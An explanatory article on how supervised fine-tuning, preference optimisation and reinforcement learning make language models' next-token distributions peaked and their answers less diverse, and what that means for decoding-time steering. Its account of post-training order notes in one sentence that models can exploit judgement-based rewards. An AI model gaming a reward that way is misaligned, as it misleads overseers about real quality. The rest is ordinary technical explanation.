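# Why preference-tuned language models have peaked next-token distributions, and how that limits steering at decoding time

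## What is a peaked next-token distribution?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often more than 100,000. At every step, the network takes in the text so far and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Together, these probabilities are the next-token distribution. The software running the model picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

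A next-token distribution is peaked when one token holds nearly all the probability. After pretraining, a language model gives several tokens a real chance at many steps. Developers then train it further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better, and afterwards its distributions are often peaked. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimates that this further training cuts the effective number of choices per token by a factor of two to five. Most methods for changing what a finished model writes without retraining it, for instance to force its answers into a fixed format or to hide a watermark in them, shift next-token probabilities. Those probabilities seem harder to shift when the distribution is peaked than when it is even.

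### From scores to a token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the prompt "So long and thanks for" with the vocabulary cut down to four candidates: "all", "the", "your" and "that". The network first produces a raw score for each token, called a logit. Here the logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $u_i$ and dividing by the total:

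$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The four exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49. So "all" gets a probability of 3.32/7.49 = 0.44, and the others get 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four logits would not change them.

Picking a token from these probabilities is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so here it writes "all", and the same prompt always produces the same text. Jurafsky and Martin object that this text is generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, which gives "all" 44 times in 100 and "that" about 8 times. But a real vocabulary also has a long tail of odd tokens. Each is very unlikely, but together they have enough probability that plain sampling picks one fairly often and spoils the sentence.

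Temperature, written τ, is the usual compromise. The software divides every logit by τ before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which gives the most likely tokens more probability, while one above 1 narrows the gaps and makes the distribution more even. Temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability, so greedy decoding gives the same result at any temperature.

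### Entropy and branching factor

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, and one can read it as the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. For a single step it is just $e^H$. The same four logits at different temperatures give:

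| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" | Entropy (nats) | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 | 3.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00002 | 0.00000004 | 0.19 | 1.21 |

The top row shows a flat distribution, where each of the four tokens contributes 0.25 × ln 4 nats, for a total of 1.39 nats, or a branching factor of 4. The bottom row shows a peaked distribution, where "all" contributes about 0.05 nats, "the" about 0.14, and the other two almost nothing, for a branching factor of 1.21. Sampling from the bottom row gives a token other than "all" about once in 20 draws, compared with more than half the time at temperature 1.

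Small differences per token compound quickly. Yang and colleagues define the branching factor for a text of N tokens as the N-th root of the effective number of possible texts, which is the exponential of the entropy of the entire output. Ten steps in a row with the distribution at temperature 1 would give about 184,000 effective continuations, while ten with the distribution in the bottom row would give about seven.

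Temperature is only a convenient way to make a peaked example. Logits of 12, 9, 1 and −5 would give exactly the bottom row at temperature 1, and this is what a peaked tuned model looks like from outside: its training has already pushed the logits apart, before anyone touches a sampling setting. (In this toy case a temperature of 10 would restore the original distribution. Real training does not multiply all logits by one constant, so in general no single temperature undoes it.)

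Measured values also depend on which tokens the experimenter discards. Yang and colleagues mostly use top-p (or nucleus) sampling with p = 0.9, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. At temperature 1, this removes "that" and lowers the branching factor from 3.36 to 2.75. In the peaked row, it removes every token except "all", and the branching factor becomes exactly 1.

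The log-odds gap measures something that entropy doesn't and that anyone steering a model needs to know: how far the target token is behind the most likely token. It is the logarithm of the most likely token's probability divided by the target's, and at temperature 1 it equals the difference between their logits. In the peaked row, the gap from "all" to "the" is 3 nats, so "the" needs a 20-fold boost relative to "all" to become equally likely. The gap from "all" to "that" is 17 nats, so "that" needs a boost of about 24 million-fold, even though both targets are in the same distribution, with an entropy of 0.19.

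### How a base model becomes a tuned model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 family of open models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a convention on plant breeders' rights.

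Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it produces a tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. It keeps the pretraining objective but trains on example answers to instructions, so the model learns to reply to instructions and how to format its replies.

Preference optimisation trains the model on comparisons instead of examples. Each prompt comes with two answers and a label for the better one, which the model learns to favour. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style, plus preferences that are hard to quantify. It often uses much less data than SFT. For the 7B reasoning version of Olmo 3, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.3 million SFT examples and about 200,000 preference pairs.

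Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards is the newest stage. The model answers problems in mathematics, coding and similar fields. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on code, and training raises the probability of answers that pass.

Some developers change this order or leave out preference training. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put preference training last, after six other reinforcement learning stages, because models can more easily exploit a reward based on judgement than one based on a test. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that go from SFT straight to checkable rewards, with no preference stage. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) adds a stage of on-policy distillation between SFT and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a teacher model supplies target probabilities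 for each token. The reinforcement learning stage then mixes preference rewards with checkable ones. Ettinger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 variants by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. A tuned model therefore may not have had preference training, and comparing a base model with a finished one cannot by itself show which stage sharpened the distribution.

### The DPO loss and KL divergence

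The older way to do preference optimisation trains a separate reward model to predict the labels, then uses reinforcement learning to find answers that it scores highly. Left alone, that search can drift a long way from ordinary text, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution $p$ has moved from another distribution $q$:

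$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. In the four-token example, the divergence of the peaked distribution (temperature 0.1) from the original (temperature 1) is 0.64 nats. In the other direction it is 2.82 nats, because "your" and "that" have appreciable probability in the original but almost none in the peaked distribution.

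Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also preserves diversity and stops the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. How well it does this depends on its weight, β. They show that the optimal model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and then rescales. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 for one answer over another multiplies the odds between them by about 148. Some of the sharpening therefore comes from the objective itself rather than from side effects of training.

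Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the same paper introduced, aims at the same solution without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. In words, the loss takes how much likelier the chosen answer has become since the start of training, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer, and is large when the difference is small or negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

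$x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model (normally the SFT model), and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference data. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

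The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. At the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 nats and that of the rejected answer by 15. The difference is then 10, and the loss falls to 0.31. The probability lost by these two answers goes to other outputs. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, argue that pushing down an already unlikely token sends most of the freed probability to the most likely one, which they call the squeezing effect. They expect it to be worst in off-policy training, where people or other models wrote the answers, and milder in on-policy training, where the current model wrote them.

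### Ways to intervene while the model writes

A decoding-time intervention changes the choice of tokens during generation and leaves the model's weights alone. There are five main kinds:

- Sampling settings, such as temperature and top-p, reshape or cut the distribution by a fixed rule that looks only at the probabilities.
- Token masks set the probability of every forbidden token to zero, for example any token that would break a required format, and rescale the rest.
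- Reweighting by an outside scorer multiplies each token's probability by a second program's estimate of how well that token serves some goal.
- Watermarks typically add a small bonus to the logits of a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary, so that someone who knows the secret can later detect the excess of those tokens.
- Hidden-state steering adds a vector to the numbers that the network computes between its layers, which changes the logits indirectly.

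Reweighting has an explicit dial. In the version that Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, use to control output format, the new probability of a token is proportional to

$$P_{\mathrm{model}}(\text{token}) \times P_{\mathrm{scorer}}(\text{format will hold} \mid \text{token})^{\gamma}$$

where γ is the steering strength. At γ = 0 the scorer has no effect, and doubling γ squares the scorer's factor.

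### Two claims about the peak

Deng and colleagues found that γ = 1 was enough to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they needed γ = 2 for two Qwen models. They measured lower entropy in the Qwen models' next-token distributions and suggested that heavier fine-tuning and preference optimisation could have narrowed them. This explanation makes two separate claims, that preference optimisation causes the peak and that the peak makes stronger interventions necessary.

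The experiment cannot show whether preference optimisation is the main cause of peaked distributions, because it compares three tuned models and no base model. Checkpoints from one model, taken before and after each training stage, could test this. If SFT removes most of the entropy before preference optimisation begins, then preference optimisation is not the main cause, however peaked the final model's distributions are.

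A peaked distribution makes it harder to steer a model by adding a bonus to a target token's logit, because the bonus must exceed the log-odds gap between the target and the most likely token before the target overtakes it. A token mask doesn't have this limit, since it removes the most likely token whether that token had 44% of the probability or 99.9%. Needing a large multiplier γ on the bonus does not by itself show that the distribution is peaked. If the scorer barely distinguishes the target from the most likely token, γ must be large even when the distribution is fairly flat.

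## How much lower is the entropy of tuned models, and at which training stage is it lost?

Post-training removes much of a language model's entropy. Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and estimated a two- to fivefold cut in effective choices, which amounts to 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. No single training stage accounts for the loss. Researchers have measured four series of checkpoints stage by stage, and two lost more entropy in SFT while the other two lost more in preference optimisation.

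### The branching-factor study

The exact branching factor depends on every answer that a model could give, and there are far too many to list. Yang and colleagues therefore estimated it from samples. They drew 50 answers for each prompt at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9, and computed

$$B \approx \exp\left(\frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50} E_k\right)$$

where $E_k$ is the average entropy per token along answer $k$. For short answers, they calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step. For long answers, they averaged −ln p over the tokens that the model had actually drawn, which takes far less computation.

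This shortcut works because the expected value of −ln p for a sampled token is the entropy at that step. The error from a single draw averages zero given the text so far, so errors at different steps are uncorrelated. The variance of their average over N tokens is therefore at most a constant divided by N. In practice, the spread was small after roughly 20 tokens.

The absolute values are probably too low, because 50 answers miss some of the rare, high-entropy continuations. One estimate kept rising as the number of samples increased from 4 to 64. Absolute values also depend on how a model's vocabulary divides text into tokens. The ratio between a base model and its own tuned version is more reliable because it avoids most of both problems.

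The study's five tasks were answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, writing about a topic without using banned words, and continuing news articles, stories and strings of random tokens. The gap between base and tuned models was widest on the random strings, where it was about tenfold. Among the models, OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, showed the smallest gap. Whether a model was tuned affected its branching factor far more than did its size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

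Yang and colleagues also report that the branching factor falls from about 12 to about 1.2 at the first positions of an answer. An appendix gives the same two numbers as averages for the Llama models, but that is hard to reconcile with an overall gap of two to five times, so they probably describe the first positions. A branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to 0.18 nats, about the same as the peaked four-token example above, so a strongly tuned model often begins its answer with almost no variation.

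The gap can also be very small. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, with temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, the branching factor was 1.31 for Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for its tuned version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the values were 1.35 and 1.31. These settings sharpen the base model's distribution before measurement, which explains part of the difference from the main results. The task probably explains some of it too, since a half-finished calculation has few sensible next tokens. The "two to five times" figure describes nearly unmodified distributions on a particular mix of tasks, and the gap may be much smaller at low temperatures.

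An average also doesn't show where in the text the choices are. If a text has two tokens, each with two equally likely options, it has four possible versions and a branching factor of 2. The branching factor is also 2 if the first token has four equally likely options and determines the second. But in that case, anyone trying to steer the model has a choice only at the first token.

### The decline along the answer

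The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer. Yang and colleagues measured it over every five tokens and saw this decline in both base and tuned models. It also fell when the prompt was a string of random tokens, so the decline cannot come only from a model working out what a meaningful task requires.

To separate this decline from the effect of tuning, they took three pairs of base and tuned models, replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of each answer with the same number of random tokens, and let the model continue. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor jumped right after the random tokens and then generally fell again as the model kept writing, but the tuned models stayed in a much lower range and narrowed again faster. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was an exception, with a branching factor of only about 1.1 to 1.4 throughout, where sampling noise can change the shape of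 the curve.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the decline comes from a model conditioning on its own text, while tuning determines how low the branching factor is and how steeply it drops early on. The fall after the cut is better evidence for this than the jump at the cut. The random tokens come from outside the model, but they are also incoherent, and the test did not include fluent text by another writer, so the jump could be a response to incoherence. After the cut, the random tokens stay in the context and only the model's own text is added, yet the branching factor still falls.

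A related test placed a surprise in the middle of a task. The model received a plan, such as one for a warehouse robot carrying a fragile package, followed by a message that reported either normal progress or a problem that made part of the plan impossible. The branching factor of the next step was higher after a problem or a message of random characters than after normal progress. The increase was smallest in the most heavily tuned models, and sometimes close to zero.

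Entropy declines over the course of an answer, and tuned models tend to write longer answers, so a tuned model could have a lower average even if it matched the base model at every position. Length does not seem to be the main explanation, because the gap is already large at the start of the answer. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) also found generally lower uncertainty per token in tuned models after taking length into account, though the size of the reduction depended heavily on the task.

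Cheng and colleagues also point out that the branching factor weights every answer equally, regardless of length. If a model is equally likely to write 10 tokens at 1 nat each or 100 tokens at 0.1 nats each, averaging over answers gives 0.55 nats and a branching factor of 1.73, while averaging over tokens gives 0.18 nats and a branching factor of 1.20. They found that longer answers from base models tended to have less entropy per token, and that this relationship mostly shifted in the positive direction in tuned models. So a tuned model has fewer choices at a typical step, but its long answers are less likely to become predictable.

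### Losses by training stage

Many developers do not release checkpoints from between training stages. Meta did not for Llama 3, and Alibaba did not publish an SFT-only version of Qwen3. The available measurements therefore come from more open projects. Yang and colleagues used OLMo 2 at two sizes and a set of checkpoints from RLHFlow, an open project that publishes training pipelines for preference optimisation. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) used Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral 7B.

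| Models | Measure | Loss at SFT | Further loss at preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor | 42.3% | 20.5% (DPO) |
| OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor | 14.9% | 25.6% (DPO) |
| RLHFlow | Branching factor | 42% (4.05 to 2.35) | 8% (2.35 to 2.17, DPO or PPO) |
| Zephyr 7B | Token entropy | 10% (1.175 to 1.055 nats) | 26% (1.055 to 0.776 nats, DPO) |

For RLHFlow and Zephyr, the last column is relative to the SFT model. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the OLMo 2 percentages for DPO are relative to the base model or the SFT model, but the larger loss occurs at the same stage either way.

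This comparison converts the entries to nats because percentages of a branching factor and percentages of an entropy are not directly comparable. SFT lowered the RLHFlow model's entropy by 0.54 nats and DPO lowered it by another 0.08, so SFT accounts for almost nine tenths of the loss. In Zephyr, SFT lowered entropy by 0.12 nats and DPO by another 0.28, so DPO accounts for about 70% of the loss.

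The OLMo 2 result is odd because the stage that matters more differs between the 7B and 13B models. Yang and colleagues suggest that this depends on the training recipe and model scale. The difference could also be partly noise, since both the OLMo 2 and RLHFlow comparisons used the story task, which has only 11 plots. The RLHFlow gap between SFT and DPO is large enough that the small sample may not matter much there, but the OLMo 2 reversal is weak evidence for an effect of scale.

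The RLHFlow checkpoints trained with DPO and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, had the same branching factor of 2.17. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects new preference judgements on the updated model's answers, kept some of the breadth that the other two removed. Yang and colleagues think the fresh answers may expose the model to parts of the solution space that a fixed dataset leaves out. That cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO also trains on answers the current model generates, and it lost as much breadth as ordinary DPO.

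In Zephyr, token entropy falls by 34% from the base model to the finished one, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats. SFT accounts for about 10 of the 34 percentage points and DPO for the other 24. Liu writes that DPO compresses token entropy by 34%, but that figure includes the fall during SFT.

The measurement has a bias that affects the base model most. Liu had each model answer 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, with greedy decoding and at most 100 tokens. The entropy at each step was computed from only the ten most likely tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. This leaves out the tail of the distribution, which is larger in base models. Suppose that the top ten tokens hold 90% of the probability in a base model and the rest is spread evenly over 1,000 others. A top-ten entropy of 1.175 nats then corresponds to a true entropy of 2.07. If a tuned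 model's top ten hold 99%, its 0.776 nats correspond to 0.89. In this invented case, the real loss would be 57% instead of 34%. Greedy decoding adds to the bias because it keeps a base model on its most predictable path. The Zephyr figures therefore probably understate the total loss. They could also attribute it to the wrong training stage, because a top-ten measurement would miss much of the effect of SFT if SFT mostly trims the tail.

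### Why example answers lower entropy

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so its effect on entropy must come from the data. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that when training with this loss has converged, a model's average entropy and average loss on the training data are equal.

The argument needs only a few lines. Let $q_i$ be the probability that token $i$ comes next in the training data, and $p_i$ the model's probability for it. The training loss is the average of $-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$. Now multiply every logit $u_i$ by a constant $c$, which one can do by rescaling the network's last layer of weights. If training has reached an optimum, a tiny change in $c$ away from 1 cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative must be zero:

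$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,u_i\right] = 0$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all positions in the training data. Since $\ln p_i = u_i - \ln Z$, where $Z$ is the softmax denominator, the entropy is $\ln Z - \sum_i p_i u_i$ and the loss is $\ln Z - \sum_i q_i u_i$. By the equation above, the entropy and the loss have the same average. The loss is also the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence of the data from the model, which is never negative. So the model ends up with at least as much entropy as its data, on average.

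Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2 models of several sizes. Entropy matched the loss on the pretraining data after pretraining, and the loss on the SFT data after SFT. The match was surprisingly precise because the models were close to convergence. Entropy fell during SFT because the example answers are more predictable than ordinary text. It also fell on pretraining text, where it no longer matched the loss after SFT, so the sharpening spread beyond text like the SFT examples.

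This gives a fairly mundane explanation for the SFT column of the table. If two developers run the same SFT procedure on different answers, their models should differ in entropy, and the model trained on answers with a more uniform style should be more peaked. However, the identity applies to text from the training set, while Yang and colleagues measured entropy on text the models generated. It also depends on the form of the SFT loss, so it does not apply to DPO.

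### Reinforcement learning, distillation and newer models

Training on the same examples for longer can lower a model's entropy further. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports token entropy for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, after different amounts of SFT and before reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. Entropy was 0.249 nats after one pass over the data and 0.120 nats after 5.8 passes. It did not fall steadily, and was higher after 3.8 passes (0.192 nats) than after 1.9 or 2.9.

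Reinforcement learning then lowered the entropy by a further 24% to 64% between steps 10 and 150. The models that started with less entropy lost a larger share of it, but the absolute losses look much more alike, at very roughly 0.05 to 0.08 nats when calculated from the starting values and percentages. The model with the lowest entropy also had the least success with repeated attempts. At its peak, it solved 48% of problems at least once in ten attempts, compared with 81% for the model with a single pass of SFT. The entropy figures come from one random seed, so the exact order of the models may not hold up.

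Distillation from a teacher model can raise or lower entropy. Zucchet and Linderman trained a small Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems with larger tuned Qwen3 models as teachers, and the effect on entropy depended mainly on the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL, which penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher uses, raised the student's entropy. Reverse KL, which penalises the student for giving probability to tokens the teacher avoids, lowered it. Training on the student's own answers instead of the teacher's raised entropy slightly, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of KL direction. When they trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct to learn from a copy of itself with access to extra feedback, reverse KL made its entropy collapse.

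None of these runs used preference data, so a peaked distribution can arise, or become more peaked, without preference optimisation. For the newer Qwen models, the overall drop is well documented, but without an SFT checkpoint, nobody outside Alibaba can attribute it to a particular training stage. Liu sampled ten answers per question from the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and grouped those with similar wording. The base model's answers formed 9.26 groups on average, compared with 3.58 for the tuned model.

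### Diversity between whole answers

The Qwen3-14B figures measure how much complete answers differ from each other, not token entropy. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. If a model splits its probability evenly between two synonyms and continues the same way after either one, its branching factor at that step is 2, but its answers are nearly identical. The branching factor is only about 1.06 when a model puts 99% on one token and 1% on another, even if the rare token leads to a completely different answer. In their data, the branching factor had no consistent correlation with a common measure of varied wording.

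Liu's results for Zephyr show how much the choice of measure matters. The average number of groups among ten answers fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO, and not SFT, drives the collapse, because the share of questions with a single group of answers rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at DPO. But the number of groups fell by almost the same amount at both stages. Liu also argues that DPO collapses the diversity of answers while it leaves most of the token entropy in place. By the number of groups, Zephyr kept 86% of the base model's diversity, compared with 66% of its top-ten entropy. (The comparison is rough, because ten samples cannot form more than ten groups, and the base model was already close to that limit.)

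By the same test, Tülu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, was almost as varied after preference optimisation as its base model. The average fell from 9.46 groups in the base model to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, a level statistically indistinguishable from the base model's. The preference data, the DPO settings, the base model or the final reinforcement learning stage might explain the difference from Zephyr.

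The most detailed study of answer diversity is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras. They compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. A separate network turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the diversity score was the average distance between these vectors. Before computing it they removed the reasoning that some of the models write first, so the score covers final answers only. The table gives the average changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

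| Olmo 3 7B version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before it answers) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training and ended with similar diversity, but they lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. The SFT answers for Think came from two related teacher models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. This fits Zucchet and Linderman's result, since answers from two similar teachers should be easier to predict.

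In the Instruct row, SFT started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. That Think model had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity. SFT on the broader data raised this to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%. So more SFT can restore diversity when the new examples are more varied, although retraining a collapsed model may also have contributed to the change.

DPO removed little from Think partly because little was left, but it also removed a smaller share, about 11% of what Think had at that point compared with about 37% for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that in a model that has already collapsed, the chosen and rejected answers are both close to what the model would write anyway, which leaves DPO with a weak training signal. The comparison cannot isolate this mechanism because the preference datasets also differed. It does show a general problem with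 attributing the loss to individual stages. A late stage can only remove what earlier stages have left, so a small loss at DPO does not show that DPO would have been harmless on a less collapsed model.

RL-Zero seems to preserve diversity, but its models also improved much less than Think and Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly on the first attempt, about the same as the base model's 56%. Think reached 93% and Instruct 80%. It is unclear how much diversity RL-Zero would keep if trained long enough to match them.

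The team also tested whether reasoning before answering causes Think's loss of diversity. They made the models skip their reasoning by starting each answer with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell on most tasks, by 32 points on one set of programming problems, but diversity hardly changed. The narrowing is therefore in the weights rather than in the answer format.

Answers can become less diverse in meaning even as their wording becomes more varied. On a story-writing task, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

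### How much of the loss is only the removal of bad answers?

A base model that gets half its sums wrong will give more varied answers than a model that gets them all right, but few people would want that extra variety back. How hard a token is to promote by steering depends on the log-odds gap, whether the token became unlikely because it led to mistakes or for reasons of style. The reason does affect whether anyone would want to promote it.

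Karouzos and colleagues separated the two kinds of loss on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured diversity once among all 16 answers and once among the correct ones only. If training had merely removed mistakes, the correct answers would have stayed as varied as before. The share of the loss that persisted among correct answers varied enormously:

- On IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements such as a certain format, it was 83%.
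- On the three sets of mathematics problems, it was between 57% and 64%.
- On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, it was 38%.
- On HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, it was less than 10%.

Removing mistakes therefore explains nearly all of the loss on HumanEval but only about a sixth of it on IFEval. These shares may be somewhat too low. The measure needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, and the base model probably gives them mostly on easy prompts, where its correct answers may be less varied. The narrowing among correct answers was often modest in absolute terms. The base model had about 1.7 effectively different correct answers per prompt, and the tuned models had 1.3 to 1.6 on most of the tasks.

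Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, make a stronger case that the loss is harmless, using questions with no single correct answer. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its tuned version, Llama 2 Chat, on 434 short questions about controversial topics. The tuned model's answers shared more words (an overlap of 0.36 instead of 0.17), but they were about eleven times as long. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave the base model's answers an average helpfulness rating of 2.2 out of 5 and the tuned model's 4.8.

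Their explanation is that tuning removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers and combines the content of several base-model answers into a single longer one. To test this, they sampled five base-model answers to each of 50 open-ended questions and asked GPT-4 whether the tuned model's answer covered the content of each one. Base-model answers that contained something new tended to be unhelpful, while helpful ones mostly repeated what the tuned model had included.

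Lake and colleagues also sorted answers to the controversial questions by the position they took. The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its position often changed from one sample to the next. The tuned model presented both sides much more often, and did so consistently. Tuning therefore increased the range of views within a single answer but reduced the variation between answers.

This is good evidence that lower diversity between answers can overstate the loss of content, but not strong evidence that nothing useful is lost. The coverage test used 50 questions and one fairly old pair of models, and five samples per question will rarely include a view that the base model gives one time in a hundred. The base model also received no example answers, so many of its replies were poor for reasons that have little to do with diversity. On IFEval, where a program can check the answers, diversity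 clearly fell even among the correct ones.

Questions about values are the hardest to settle, because no one can filter for correct answers. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, Karouzos and colleagues found that Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity of meaning. Some of this loss could be the merging that Lake and colleagues describe, since two answers that each present both sides will have similar vectors. According to a classifier that detects contradictions, Think's answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, but Instruct's did not. The Think result could reflect a real range of positions or simple inconsistency, and the measurements do not distinguish between the two.

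## How does preference optimisation squeeze probability onto the likeliest token?

The squeezing effect comes from the softmax function. Ren and Sutherland proved, for a single training step in a simplified model, that pushing down one token's probability always raises that of the most likely other token. If the distribution is very peaked and the pushed-down token was already unlikely, every token except the most likely one loses probability. Small language models trained with DPO showed much the same behaviour. But the size of the effect depends on which tokens training pushes down, and training also pushes up the chosen answer at the same time, which can cancel the effect.

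### One training step

Suppose that training pushes down token $y$. It moves the logits in the direction that lowers $\ln p_y$ fastest. With an effective step size $s$, the new logits are

$$u_i' = u_i + s\,p_i \;\; (i \neq y), \qquad u_y' = u_y + s\,(p_y - 1)$$

The logit of $y$ falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability. Softmax divides the exponential of $y$'s logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so $p_y$ shrinks when $y$'s logit falls or when another logit rises. Raising the likeliest token's logit increases that sum more than raising any other logit by the same amount.

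A token can have a higher logit and still lose probability, because the other logits rise too. For any token except $y$, the new probability divided by the old one is

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_i} = \frac{e^{s p_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = p_y\,e^{s(p_y - 1)} + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,e^{s p_j}$$

$Z$ is the average factor by which the exponentials change, weighted by the old probabilities. The likeliest token other than $y$ has the largest factor, which is above the average, so its probability must rise. The factor for $y$ is the only one below 1, so the probability of $y$ must fall. Both results hold for any starting distribution and any positive step size.

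The remaining tokens can go either way. A token gains only if $s\,p_i$ is greater than $\ln Z$, and for small steps this means that its probability must exceed roughly

$$\sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

The sum of the squared probabilities is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. It is tiny for a flat distribution and close to 1 for a peaked one, so the threshold for gaining probability rises as the distribution sharpens.

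### Flat, uneven and peaked distributions

Ren and Sutherland make separate claims for three kinds of distribution, and this threshold accounts for all of them.

In a flat distribution over $V$ tokens, the sum of squares and $p_y$ both equal $1/V$, so the threshold is zero. Every other token gains the same amount, as one might naively expect from pushing a token down.

In an uneven distribution, the threshold usually lies between the likely and the unlikely tokens, so likely tokens tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. Ren and Sutherland describe this as a trend, not a guarantee. If $y$ is likely enough, the threshold drops below zero and all the other tokens gain probability.

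In a very peaked distribution, only the likeliest token can exceed the threshold. If that token has a probability of 0.95 and $y$ has almost none, the threshold is about 0.90, so every other token loses probability, including tokens that don't appear in the training example.

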